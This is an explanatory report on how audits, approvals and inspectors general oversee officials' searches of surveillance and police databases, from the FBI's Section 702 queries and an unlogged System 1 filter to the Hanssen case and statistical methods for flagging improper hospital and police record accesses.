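Only the last group involved the kind of misjudgment that had led to the search for donors, and it amounts to one search in 500. Approval explains some of the improvement, because a lawyer now reads the facts before the search happens, but an agent can still mistype an approved phone number. The failure rate dropped by two thirds between 2021 and 2022, before most searches needed anyone's permission, so the earlier changes to software, training and written reasons must have caused much of the improvement. Most of the 59 searches that met the standard but broke another rule lacked a lawyer's approval, and nearly half of those took place in the first two months, while staff were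 getting used to the requirement.

Since March 2022 the FBI has required special approval for sensitive searches. The deputy director must approve those aimed at politicians, candidates, political organisations and journalists, and a lawyer must approve those aimed at religious organisations and their leaders. In the year after April 2024 the auditors found no sensitive search that failed the query standard, though nine had gone ahead without the right approval. In seven of these, a user noted on the form that searches about the news media required the deputy director's permission but never asked for it, and the lawyer who approved the form did not mention it. The FBI kept no record of the requests its deputy director refused, so it is unknown how many bad searches the rule prevented. Sensitive searches still rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The FBI attributed the increase to operational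 need and to staff having learned the procedure, though it had not studied the question.

The last reform, which the 2024 law also required, was the audit of every labelled U.S. person query. Each week the FBI sends its logs to Justice Department lawyers, who have no direct access to its systems. The lawyers compare each search with the typed reason and the approval form, question the user if something is missing, and report violations to the court and Congress. The FBI's own audit office, which the bureau downgraded in 2025, separately checked the same searches.

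It is hard to say how many improper searches this complete audit prevented, because it began on the same day as universal approval. Its clearer benefit is a reliable count that avoids the problems of sampling. The earlier, partial audits arguably achieved more, because they uncovered the batch searches and the bad default, which led to the other reforms. One weakness of the complete audit as evidence is that the inspector general did not re-examine any searches and relied on the department's lawyers for every verdict.

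Penalties played a smaller part. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI ruled on more than 800 cases of improper searching and found negligence in six. It referred one employee for investigation of possible deliberate or reckless misconduct over unapproved searches relating to members of media organisations.

### Searches that the audit missed

The complete audit covered only searches that an FBI employee had labelled as U.S. person queries. If the user labelled an American as a foreigner, the software did not require a reason or an approval, and the search did not appear on the list that the lawyers checked in full. In 2021 the lawyers found more than 60,000 mislabelled searches, and over 90% of the errors were of this kind.

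Labelling has since improved a great deal. After the 2024 law, the lawyers sampled about 11,000 searches with a foreign label and found that 66 (0.6%) were really for Americans. At that rate, every 100,000 searches with a foreign label would include about 600 for Americans. One user with outdated guidance had made 37 of the 66. One of the six negligent employees had deliberately labelled an American as a foreigner to avoid typing a reason. That search would have met the standard, but an employee with something to hide could use the same trick.

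This makes the choice of what to audit look odd, because two offices were examining the same 9,089 labelled searches, almost all of them proper and approved by a lawyer beforehand. Nobody reviewed more than a sample of the rest. The inspector general called the overlap potentially wasteful and suggested that the FBI's auditors concentrate on what the department's lawyers did not cover. Searches with a foreign label seem the obvious place to start. At least one field office already requires a reason and a lawyer's approval for all its Section 702 searches, and its staff told the inspector general that the burden was reasonable.

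FBI staff run most of their Section 702 searches in one database, which the inspector general calls System 1, and a small number in another, System 2. The second gap was that the FBI's audit office did not obtain System 2's logs until March 2025, almost a year after it began auditing "all" U.S. person queries. It finished an audit of System 2 the next month. The department's lawyers receive logs from both systems, so this gap may have affected only the internal audit.

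The most serious gap involved a filter in System 1. A user could select a phone number or email address that the government was monitoring, see a list of everyone who had been in contact with it, and read any contact's communications with the target. The FBI did not treat this as a query, so the software did not record it, prompt for a reason or check for approval. The Justice Department's lawyers became aware of the filter around August 2024 and told the FISA Court. After studying it, they concluded that each use was a query and that some uses were probably U.S. person queries.

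The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025 at the lawyers' direction. It restored the filter later that year, after changing the software to log each use and to show the same prompts as for any other search. Because earlier uses were not recorded, nobody can say how many times agents had used the filter, whom they had picked or whether they had good reason. The figure of 98.6% compliance for the year from April 2024 therefore leaves out an unknown number of searches.

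The main defence of the filter is that it only narrowed what the user could already see. The department's lawyers reasoned that if the first search was proper, most, though not necessarily all, of the filtered searches would probably have met the query standard too. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff similarly describe queries in general as a way to focus on communications the government has already lawfully collected.

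That is a fair answer to the suspicion that agents were using the filter to reach new material, but a weaker excuse for not logging its use. Every U.S. person query narrows a lawful collection to one American, and Congress wrote the rules on reasons and approvals for that step. With the filter, an agent could start from a foreign target and then single out an American correspondent without the lawyer's approval that this second step should have required. The lawyers found no sign that anyone had used the filter to search for politicians or journalists, but they lacked the records that would have been the best evidence.

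Auditors could not have found this problem by reading query logs, because the searches did not appear in them. The department's lawyers have spotted other troublesome functions in System 1 by sitting with FBI staff as they worked. A query audit therefore needs people who examine the software as well as the logs and check whether each way of retrieving information leaves a record.

### Did agents stop making searches they should have made?

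The FBI now makes far fewer searches for Americans in Section 702 data. The table gives the number of search terms used by the FBI and, for comparison, by the other three agencies that can search the data. The FBI's years run from December to November, and the agencies count search terms slightly differently.

| Year | FBI | NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | 4,684 |
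| 2023 | 57,094 | about 3,800 |
| 2024 | 5,518 | 7,845 |
| 2025 | 7,413 | 7,724 |

Officials at the FBI and the Justice Department worry that agents are avoiding searches that could reveal a threat. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General about long approval forms, "audit fatigue" from answering two sets of auditors, and colleagues who feared "FISA jail", their name for the penalties. Many searches also find nothing, which makes the paperwork seem pointless. According to the privacy board's staff, some agents may be reading through the data by hand instead. That would be slow and bad for privacy, because agents may read more of other people's messages and a query audit would not cover it.

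The evidence for this chilling effect is thin. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department has studied why the numbers fell. Witnesses who ran searches said they were not reluctant themselves but had heard of others who were. Much of the earlier total consisted of accidental searches and indiscriminate batches, which the reforms were meant to eliminate. The NSA already required approval for every U.S. person query, and the Justice Department reviews all such queries that the three other agencies run or approve, yet those agencies' combined total roughly doubled between 2023 and 2024. Approval and auditing do not seem to prevent analysts from searching when they have a reason.

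That comparison cannot rule out a problem at the FBI, whose work is mostly domestic and whose staff faced new penalties along with the new forms. Searches fell by more than 90% in a single year, long after the FBI had fixed the software default, and a fall that large deserves a proper study. Investigators could sample closed national security cases, run the searches that agents were entitled to make but didn't, and see whether they would have turned up anything important. Without such work, the small recovery in 2025 is hard to interpret. Staff may have grown more confident, or the increase may be partly due to the FBI starting to count searches made with the filter.

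### Should a judge approve the search?

Critics of the FBI want a court to approve searches in advance. In November 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to require a warrant or other court order before agencies search Section 702 data for Americans' private communications. Agencies could still search for foreigners without an order. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought such a rule, says he has never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

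The case for a warrant is about who approves the search. At present an FBI lawyer approves it and a Justice Department lawyer audits it, so both work for the department that wants the information. The compliance rate does not answer this objection, because it shows that staff follow the query standard as the department interprets it. The critics think that standard is too weak for reading an American's messages.

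Supporters of the present system reply that a warrant requirement would block useful searches. The privacy board's staff say they learned of several threats to life and infrastructure since 2023 that the government averted partly through U.S. person queries, but readers of the public version of their report cannot judge how a warrant rule would have affected those cases. The objection is strongest when the American is a potential victim. An investigator who wants to know whether foreign hackers have broken into a power company has no probable cause to think the company is a criminal or a foreign agent. A warrant rule would need an exception for such cases, or the investigator would need the company's consent.

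The internal reforms forced the FBI to be more selective, which has weakened the objection that a warrant rule would overburden the courts. In 2022 the FBI ran more than 300 searches a day, too many for any court to examine individually. In 2025 it ran about 20 a day, and an exception for emergencies and consenting victims would further reduce the number that needed a warrant.

From 2018 the law required the FBI to get an order from the FISA Court before reading the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2023 the FBI had never applied for such an order, although the government had reported a handful of cases in which it should have. When the Justice Department reported that the FBI had made no crime-only searches for Americans in a three-month period, the court said that this "strains credulity". In 2024 Congress banned most crime-only searches.

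That experience counts against relying on a warrant alone. A judge sees only the searches that agents bring to court, and only audits revealed that agents were not bringing all the ones they should. The FBI also would not have asked a judge to approve its use of a filter that it did not regard as a search. A warrant rule would let someone independent of the FBI decide whether to allow a search, which an internal audit cannot do, but the court would still need auditors to find out whether the FBI was following the rule.

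### The law after June 2026

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 after attempts at a temporary extension failed in Congress, according to *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (Tucker, 2026), an Associated Press report. Collection has continued because the law lets agencies keep collecting until a certification expires, and the FISA Court had approved a one-year certification in March, in an opinion that remains secret. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that the certification will expire on 17 March 2027.

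The court approves the rules on searches each year, so the FBI presumably still has to require reasons and approvals. The complete audit is less secure, because the 2024 law set the Justice Department's duty to check every U.S. person query to end no later than 20 April 2026. The inspector general wanted the department to continue the checks after the duty ended.

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said the plan was to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress takes office (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also wants to act before then, because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702". Advocacy groups oppose using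 the defence bill (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*). On 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* reported nothing newer on 4 December.

The compliance figures did not save the law in June. Sledge reports that Democratic support collapsed that spring after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist and former mortgage official, to temporarily lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. That office helps oversee the FBI's searches.

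## What happens when the person to be audited is in charge?

Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, a small town near Atlanta, searched the Flock license-plate network about 600 times for the cars of his ex-girlfriend, Marci Bakely, and her teenage daughter. He did this over about 13 months, sometimes dozens of times in a week and often between midnight and 4 a.m. A supervisor should have noticed that pattern in a patrol officer's audit log, but Steffman was the supervisor. "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Bakely asked the Washington Post, whose investigation The Philadelphia Inquirer republished.

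### Police chiefs and sheriffs

Steffman revealed his own search in July 2024, when he texted Bakely that he had used a "Flock camera" to look her up and insisted he would never do it again. Months later she heard on the local news about Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects public search logs. She entered her plate and found hundreds of searches. In August 2025 she asked a judge for a restraining order. The judge refused because Bakely could not prove the stalking was continuing, but suggested she complain to the county sheriff. The sheriff's office passed the case to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation, and state agents arrested Steffman that November. He died the following April, before his trial, in what officials called a suicide.

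Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, has cited a very similar case as evidence that the company's safeguards work, because investigators used its logs. The logs helped here too, once somebody outside the department looked at them. But Bakely knew to look only because of a text message that Steffman did not have to send, and she could look only because of a website that relies on public records requests. The same search would be harder now because Flock has removed plate numbers from the logs it shares between agencies.

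Braselton's town manager and council were better placed than Bakely to ask for the chief's searches, but they seem to have suspected nothing. Five days before the state announced Steffman's arrest, the town posted a photograph of him with the mayor and council, celebrating his 20 years of service. New York University's Policing Project found that thirteen states require police departments to audit license plate searches. These laws do little to check a chief, because the chief runs the department that does the auditing. They would do more if they required another agency to audit the chief's searches.

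A sheriff is harder still to supervise, because voters elect him and he has no employer. In Jerome County, Idaho, a prosecutor complained to the state attorney general about the sheriff, George Oppedyk. Over the following weeks, Oppedyk looked up his wife's car several times a day, according to his successor, Gary Taylor. Oppedyk argued that he was checking the system's reliability. That might explain a search or two, but hardly weeks of them. The attorney general concluded that he could not prove a crime, and Oppedyk resigned with more than two years of his term left. Taylor asked what would deter others if a sheriff could do this without punishment.

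### Name checks and background files for the White House

A president can find out what a police database holds on someone without a login, by having an aide ask the agency. For decades White House staff asked the FBI for "name checks", in which the bureau searched its files for a person's name and sent back a summary. The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry into the intelligence agencies, described the political uses of these requests in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). Lyndon Johnson's White House asked for checks on journalists and other critics, and on the staff of Barry Goldwater, Johnson's opponent in the 1964 election. Before America entered the Second World War, Franklin Roosevelt asked the FBI to file the names of people who sent him telegrams opposing his defence policy.

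The committee could reconstruct many of the requests because FBI officials had written memos about them. These memos were in effect an audit log, but nobody independent read them until the Senate obtained the files, more than a decade after the Goldwater checks. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, depended on the president for his job and had little reason to object to the requests.

The people being looked into were unlikely to find out for themselves. Daniel Schorr, a CBS reporter, was an exception. In 1971 an aide to Richard Nixon's chief of staff asked the FBI for information about him, and agents started interviewing people who knew him. Schorr heard about the interviews, and the White House claimed it had been considering him for a job. If the FBI had only searched its files, he would probably have heard nothing.

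In late 1993 and early 1994, the office that handled security passes in Bill Clinton's White House requested and received FBI background files on hundreds of people who no longer worked there, including many officials from earlier Republican administrations. The requests came to light in 1996, when a House committee investigating the dismissal of the White House travel staff found a request for the file of Billy Dale, the former head of the travel office, which the White House had made seven months after firing him.

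The forms carried the printed name of Bernard Nussbaum, the White House counsel, although staff in the pass office had prepared them. The FBI treated such forms as routine. Its director, Louis Freeh, later said that the system had relied on "good faith and honor". The requests therefore went through a kind of prior approval, but the FBI based that approval only on the form.

Republicans suspected that the White House was looking for damaging information on political opponents. Robert Ray, the independent counsel who reported on the affair in 2000, found no substantial and credible evidence that senior White House officials had sought the files. The pass office's staff had apparently worked from an outdated list of pass holders. A federal judge who dismissed a lawsuit over the files in 2010 reached a similar view. Even if the requests were an innocent mistake, the controls were weak, because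 a request for hundreds of opponents' files looked the same to the FBI as a request to renew a cleaner's pass.

After the scandal, the White House generally had to get a person's written consent before requesting their file. Consent is an even stronger protection than notice, and it is practical here because people who want a White House pass have a reason to agree. It could not work for a criminal suspect or for an American whose name turns up in a foreigner's messages.

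### Unmasking: whose request is it?

The NSA normally hides Americans' names in its intelligence reports behind phrases such as "U.S. person 1". An official who receives a report can ask the agency to reveal, or "unmask", a name by explaining why it is needed to understand the intelligence. NSA staff decide whether to agree, and the agency records the request, the report it concerns and the justification. On paper, this is a better system than most police forces have, because it combines a stated reason, prior approval by another agency and an audit log.

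In 2017 Republicans accused members of the outgoing Obama administration of unmasking Donald Trump's associates for political purposes. In May 2020 Richard Grenell, Trump's acting Director of National Intelligence, declassified an NSA list of officials who might have received the name of Michael Flynn, Trump's first national security adviser, through unmasking requests. The list covered requests that the NSA handled between the 2016 election and the end of January 2017. It included Joe Biden, who by May 2020 was running against Trump.

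The list did not show that Biden or anyone else on it had asked for Flynn's name. The NSA's director, Paul Nakasone, explained in a covering memo that 16 authorised people had submitted the requests on behalf of the listed officials. He could not confirm that the officials had ever seen the name. Samantha Power, Obama's ambassador to the United Nations, had earlier told the House Intelligence Committee that she had not made many of the requests logged in her name, according to Trey Gowdy, a Republican who questioned her.

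Senior officials have good reasons to delegate these requests. An intelligence briefer may expect the ambassador to ask who "U.S. person 1" is, and may request the name before the meeting. But if the log lists only the ambassador, no one can tell from it whether she asked for the name, so she could deny a request she made or be blamed by critics for someone else's. The log needs to identify the official who wanted the name, the person who submitted the request and everyone who received the answer. In January 2018 Dan Coats, then the Director of National Intelligence, moved towards this by requiring agencies to record the names or titles of the recipients and a factual justification for each request.

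Attorney General William Barr had meanwhile asked John Bash, a federal prosecutor, to review the Obama-era requests. Bash found no evidence that senior officials had made them for political or other improper reasons around the 2016 election. His finding carries some weight because he was working for an administration that would have welcomed the opposite conclusion. The Justice Department did not publish it, and it became public in 2022 after BuzzFeed News sued.

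The log of unmasking requests also could not have explained the best-known leak of the period, about Flynn's calls with the Russian ambassador. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that the FBI had circulated its own account of the calls without masking his name, so officials who read it did not need to request that he be unmasked. As with the filter in the FBI's Section 702 system, officials could learn a name without leaving an entry in the log.

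### How much protection does an inspector general have?

Inspectors general exist partly to investigate cases like these. Under the Inspector General Act of 1978, they can open their own investigations, demand documents and report their findings to Congress. They work inside the agencies they investigate, but the law generally bars the head of an agency from stopping an investigation.

Several of the agencies with the most powerful search systems are exceptions. The Secretary of Defense, whose department includes the NSA, can halt an inspector general's investigation to protect national security. The Attorney General can do so when an investigation needs sensitive information about matters such as intelligence or current criminal cases, and the CIA's director has a similar power. Congress must then receive an explanation, within 30 days for the Defense and Justice Departments and within seven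 for the CIA.

Formal use of these powers seems rare. In January 1998 Attorney General Janet Reno used hers to delay a report about the CIA, Nicaraguan rebels and cocaine trafficking, and she allowed its publication that July. The duty to tell Congress probably discourages leaders from using the power in an embarrassing case, but it does not cover subtler obstruction, such as answering requests for documents slowly.

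Removal is the bigger threat. A president may dismiss an inspector general, but must give Congress 30 days' notice and specific reasons. On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, Trump dismissed 17 with immediate effect, in a White House email that gave only "changing priorities" as the reason, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. Eight sued. Agency heads had cut off their access to buildings, devices and networks, according to the case summary in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, so they could not have finished their investigations even by working unpaid.

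The government's lawyers argued that the president could remove inspectors general "at any time and with no preconditions". They said the duty to notify Congress was separate from the power to dismiss because it was in a different sentence of the law, as quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. Judge Ana Reyes disagreed in September 2025 and wrote that it was "obvious" that Trump had broken the law. She still refused to reinstate the eight inspectors general he had dismissed, because he could give Congress the required notice and dismiss them again after 30 days.

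Mark Greenblatt, who lost his post as the Interior Department's inspector general in the same purge, told Government Executive (2025) that he hoped the ruling would lead to better protections. If the remedy for an unlawful dismissal is at most another month in the job, the law gives Congress time to protest but does not protect inspectors general from removal. By then Trump had nominated replacements at five of the agencies, and the Senate had confirmed one.

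Reyes left the remaining claims undecided while the Supreme Court considered whether presidents could dismiss the heads of independent agencies. In June 2026 the court ruled that presidents can dismiss them without cause (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Inspectors general had less protection to lose than members of independent commissions, because the law never required a president to prove misconduct before removing an inspector general. But the ruling may encourage the government to argue that even the notice requirement unconstitutionally limits the president.

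The purge did not include the Justice Department's inspector general, whose office examined the FBI's searches later that year. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board also reviews surveillance, but Trump removed its Democratic appointees in January 2025, which left it without a quorum, according to CAFE's *Surveillance Unchecked at Kash Patel’s FBI*.

### The FBI as a test case

In 2020 Attorney General William Barr authorised an Office of Internal Auditing at the FBI, led by an assistant director, to examine the bureau's use of its surveillance powers. In March 2025 the FBI told staff that the office would become part of the Inspection Division, which investigates misconduct by agents, and would no longer have its own assistant director. The assistant director, Cindy Hall, left in April, and an acting section chief took over, reporting to the head of the Inspection Division.

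Accounts differ. The Independent's *FBI closes unit that watched for misuse of national security surveillance* repeated a New York Times report that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had closed the office. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General described a reorganisation that still awaited the department's approval, and staff said their mission had not changed. The FBI told Congress that Hall had left voluntarily, but a former official told the Times that the bureau had forced her out, according to The New American's *FBI Shuts Down Internal FISA Watchdog*.

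The office was already weak. Its national security unit had three employees, three contractors and more than a dozen vacant posts, and a government hiring freeze had stopped it from hiring the candidates it had found. The contract that supplied half the team was due to end in 2026. The office had no lawyers of its own and had to consult the FBI's when it was unsure whether a search met the standard.

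The FBI's downgrading of the office matters less than it might have, because the Justice Department's National Security Division was auditing the same searches from outside the bureau. The inspector general's witnesses wanted that arrangement to continue, partly because the division did not answer to the FBI's leaders. Having two sets of auditors check the same searches looks wasteful in a normal year, but it gives some protection when a director can downgrade one of them. An attorney general's memo had set the office's rank, and the FBI disregarded it without waiting for the current attorney general's approval.

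#### Who approves a search for a politician?

Paul Abbate, the deputy director who decided on searches for politicians and journalists until January 2025, told the inspector general that he had read each request in detail and refused several. He said he sometimes refused because he thought the search would look bad, and sometimes because he thought the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Another witness remembered two or three refusals.

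The FBI keeps no record of refused requests, so nobody could check these accounts. Such records would matter more in an audit of leaders than in one of ordinary agents. An approved search is likely to have a respectable justification on file. If a senior official pressed an agent to search for a political rival and Abbate said no, the refused request might be the only evidence of the attempt. Keeping it would take almost no extra work, since the user has already filled in the form.

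Dan Bongino became deputy director in March 2025 and declined the inspector general's request for an interview. The inspector general decided not to try to compel one, mainly because Bongino had held the job for only about five weeks of the year under review. That was a defensible use of limited time, but it allowed the person with the most sensitive approval power in the system to refuse, without consequence, to discuss how he used it. The review did not cover most of his time in office, including much of the year in which sensitive searches rose sharply.

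There is no evidence that Bongino approved an improper search. One witness thought he at first handled requests much as Abbate had. He also decided against letting supervisors, as well as lawyers, approve ordinary searches for Americans.

#### The ban on political appointees

In the 2024 law that reformed Section 702, Congress tried to keep politics out of these decisions by barring political appointees from approving sensitive searches and batches. The inspector general found no violations, but the FBI's personnel department said the director was the bureau's only political appointee. Trump had announced the selection of Bongino, a former conservative commentator who had never worked for the FBI. The bureau nevertheless gave him a career executive post through the process it had used for previous deputies, so he could approve searches that the law barred Patel, the director, from approving.

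The ban stops the director from signing the form, so a search the White House wants has to go through another person. But the ban depends on the legal category of a job, and a president's ally can hold a career post. It also applies only to approval. A director could suggest a search to a subordinate, who would then submit it under his own name, just as the NSA's log recorded requests in the names of people who may not have made them. If the form had a box for who first proposed the search, the subordinate would at least have to name the director or lie.

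Congress gave its own members an extra protection. If the FBI searches for a member's name or other personal details, its director must promptly tell that member and the leaders of Congress, unless he decides that doing so would impede an investigation. The FBI told the inspector general that it had made no such notifications in the year under review. A member who receives no notice can't know whether the FBI did not search or the director used the exception. Only an auditor with the logs could tell, so this extra protection still depends on the audit.

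### When the CIA searched its investigators' computers

In 2009 the Senate Intelligence Committee began to investigate how the CIA had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects. The agency insisted that the committee's staff read its documents in a CIA building, on CIA-supplied computers. It agreed to stay out of the part of the network where the staff did their own work. But CIA technicians ran the network, so the agency under investigation had administrator access to its investigators' files.

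By January 2014 CIA officials suspected that the staff had obtained an internal review that the agency had not meant to share, and CIA employees searched the staff's side of the network to find out. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the committee, accused the CIA of the search in a Senate speech that March. John Brennan, the CIA's director, denied that the agency had hacked into Senate computers. The CIA had also reported the staff to the Justice Department for possible crimes. Feinstein said that the CIA lawyer who made that report was named more than 1,600 times in the committee's study.

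The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, found that five employees (two lawyers and three computer staff) had improperly accessed the committee's files or caused others to do so. Employees had also read some of the Senate staff's emails. The accusation against the Senate staff had rested on inaccurate information. Brennan apologised to Feinstein in July 2014.

Buckley was able to establish the facts despite the public denial of his own director, Brennan, but Brennan appointed the board that considered discipline. In January 2015 the board, led by former senator Evan Bayh, recommended none because it found that the agreement with the Senate had been unclear and the employees had acted reasonably. The Justice Department declined to pursue either side, and nobody at the CIA was punished.

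A reviewer's searches can be as revealing as those of the person under review. Anyone who could read the Senate staff's files could see which documents interested them and prepare a defence. Reviewers should therefore work on a copy of the log, on machines the agency does not run. The FBI's arrangement comes closer to this, since the Justice Department's lawyers work from copies of the logs. However, they still have to ask the FBI's auditors and agents for anything missing.

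### Which checks survived pressure from above

Political rivalry helps explain why some of these inquiries succeeded. A Republican House committee found the Clinton White House's file requests, and a Republican administration ordered the review of Obama-era unmasking. But rivals also have a reason to exaggerate, and in both cases later reviews reached milder conclusions than the accusers had. Rivalry isn't essential, either. Feinstein accused the CIA director of a president from her own party, and the Church Committee, which had a Democratic majority, exposed Roosevelt and Johnson, both Democrats.

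Feinstein was better protected than an inspector general because Brennan could not remove her and the Constitution protects what senators say in debate. She could therefore describe the CIA's search without its permission. In December 2014 her committee published a long summary of its findings on interrogation. The Georgia state agents who arrested Steffman were also beyond his control, as was the public website that gave Bakely her evidence. The FBI's audit office and the privacy board had no such protection, and both lost much of their power within a few months of the change of president.

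The FISA Court is better protected, because its judges have life tenure as federal judges. But the court sees very little directly and relies on Justice Department lawyers, who must report every violation they discover. The attorney general could not easily order them to hide a violation, since they would be deceiving a court and risking their careers. He could more easily cut their staff and the time they have to look for violations, especially now that the legal duty to check every search for an American has expired.

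Congress also kept some power over the whole system by making Section 702 temporary. Once Democratic support collapsed in 2026, the president could not keep the law in force by himself. But Sledge reports that by November Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, was pushing with Himes to renew the law before the new Congress arrived. An expiry date gives Congress a regular chance to demand stronger audits, but its members have to be willing to let the programme lapse.

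## How do reviewers pick improper queries out of millions?

Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow on and off between 1979 and 2001, looked through the bureau's case files to check whether anyone suspected him. He searched for his name in several spellings, his home address and "dead drops", the hidden places where spies leave packages for their handlers, according to the Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs' *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002). He also ran more than 20 searches on the Clinton family. The system logged his searches, but the FBI read such logs only after someone made an allegation, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003).

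In spring 1999, Hanssen's searches led him to the FBI's hunt for a spy working for Russia. He was the spy, but investigators were following an innocent CIA officer, whose name he found within a day. The discovery helped persuade him to resume spying that July. A reviewer who had questioned his searches in the spring might have kept him from resuming.

Hanssen searched for his own name and "dead drop", which the FBI's security chief, Kenneth Senser, later told Time was "kind of a clue". But Hanssen had spent most of his career in Soviet counterintelligence, where agents had good reason to search for terms like "dead drop", and his searches were a tiny fraction of those run by FBI staff. Reviewers need a way to find the few searches worth questioning, and enough information to recognise them.

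### What a random sample catches

The simplest method is to review a random share of all queries. Call that share f, and let r be the probability that a reviewer who sees an improper query recognises it as improper. A single improper query then escapes with probability 1 − fr. If a user makes k improper queries, and each has the same independent chance of escaping, the probability of catching that user at least once is

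1 − (1 − fr)ᵏ

The table applies this to the 179 searches alleged against the Milwaukee officer, and to someone who searches only once.

| Share reviewed (f) | Recognition (r) | Chance of catching 179 searches | Chance of catching one search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 50% | 59% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 83% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% | 83% | 1% |

The last two rows match because the formula depends only on f multiplied by r. Raising recognition from 5% to 100% therefore has the same effect as reviewing 20 times as many searches. But reviewing that many searches takes about 20 times as many reviewers, while typing a case number or a specific sentence takes the user a few seconds. The recorded reason therefore matters more than the size of the sample. If everyone types "investigation", a bigger sample mostly gives reviewers more entries they cannot judge.

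Reviewers can also recognise improper searches more often by looking at more than one entry at a time. For each search they draw, they could be shown every search the same user has made for the same target. A 1% sample would still have an 83% chance of including at least one of the 179 searches, and the reviewer would then see the whole series. The formula's assumption of independence can also fail in a way that helps the user, because a reviewer who has accepted a vague reason once may go on accepting it.

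Random sampling is unlikely to catch someone who rarely misuses a system. Even if reviewers recognise every improper search they see, a 1% sample gives them only a 1% chance of catching an officer who looks up a neighbour once. A user would have to make 69 improper searches before the sample was more likely than not to include one.

### Why most alarms are false

Software can check every query, but it produces false alarms. Suppose that 100 queries in a million are improper, and that a detector flags 99% of the improper queries and 1% of the proper ones. It will flag 99 improper queries and 9,999 proper ones, so fewer than one in 100 flagged queries is improper. Checking every flagged query at 15 minutes each would take about 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

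A more sensitive version of this detector would find at most one more improper query. Cutting its false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the false flags to about 100, so roughly half of all flags would be genuine. A detector that found only 50 of the improper queries at the lower false alarm rate would probably be more useful than the original, because reviewers could check every query it flagged.

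Much of the published research comes from hospitals, which, like police forces, give staff wide access because delays can be dangerous. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that staff at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville opened records about 1.8 million times each workday and set off more than 30,000 alerts. Privacy offices can investigate only a tiny fraction of that number. The office at Johns Hopkins handled about 20 to 40 cases a month and had confirmed 237 violations in all, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Don’t Access That Medical Record If You Don’t Have To* (2018).

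Reviewers can cut false alarms by combining signs of misuse. Some employees look up their own names out of curiosity, and counterintelligence agents look up dead drops for work, but few people have an innocent reason to do both. If two unrelated signs each appear in the records of 1% of innocent users, both appear in the records of only 0.01%. In practice many signs are related, so the gain is smaller.

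### Relatives, night shifts and repeated targets

Most alert systems start with simple rules. At Vanderbilt, Yan and colleagues studied rules that flagged employees who opened the record of a patient who shared their surname, department or address, or lived within half a mile of them. The rules flagged about 420 of roughly 356,000 accesses a day, counting repeated accesses by the same employee to the same patient's record only once daily.

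A rule that flags shared surnames picks out strangers called Smith and misses a sister who has changed her name. Also requiring a shared address would cut roughly 254 daily surname alerts to about 48, and those pairs are much more likely to be relatives. A rule that flags off-duty searches would have flagged the Braselton police chief's searches after midnight, but it would also flag a detective called out to a murder, and it depends on an accurate rota.

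Searching repeatedly for the same person is a stronger sign. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees' Unauthorized Access*, followed 444 medical staff whom a hospital's software had caught opening records improperly. Of the 225 who were not warned during the trial, 90 did it again, 326 times in all, and 313 of those times they went back to the same patient. A rule that flags repeated searches for the same person would fit this pattern, but it would also flag doctors and nurses who return to a patient's record for their work. Almost 80% of the accesses in the Vanderbilt logs were by an employee who had already opened that record the same day. The rule works only if the software first excludes people with a known reason to return.

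In Hanssen's time, if an employee searched for certain restricted files without permission to see them, the FBI's case system showed the employee nothing and sent the agent in charge a "silent hit". That agent knew the case, so could judge far better than a central auditor whether a colleague had a legitimate reason to look for the file. But staff often failed to restrict files properly. The Commission for the Review of FBI Security Programs found that about 500 of the documents Hanssen opened should have had tighter restrictions.

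### Matching each access to a documented reason

Fabbri and LeFevre (2011), in *Explanation-Based Auditing*, looked for evidence that an access was proper. Their software searches a hospital's other records for a link between the patient and the employee who opened the file. If Alice had an appointment with Dr Dave, that explains why he opened her file. If Nurse Nick usually works with Dr Dave, the same appointment can explain Nick's access too. The hospital had no list of who worked with whom, so the software inferred working groups from which employees opened the same patients' records. Reviewers can then concentrate on the accesses the software can't explain.

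The researchers tested this on a week of logs from the University of Michigan Health System, with 4.5 million accesses by about 12,000 users. On the last day, their method explained more than 94% of accesses. At that rate, up to 270,000 accesses a week would remain unexplained. That is too many to investigate individually but a good starting point for other rules.

Much of the 94% comes from repeat accesses, which made up most of the log and which the method explains by the earlier access. When an employee was opening a patient's record for the first time, Fabbri and LeFevre could explain about 11% of accesses using appointments, visits and documents involving that employee. Adding data on laboratory tests, medicines and X-rays, along with the inferred working groups, raised this to 73%, but the longer chains of connection also explained more of the fake accesses the researchers had created.

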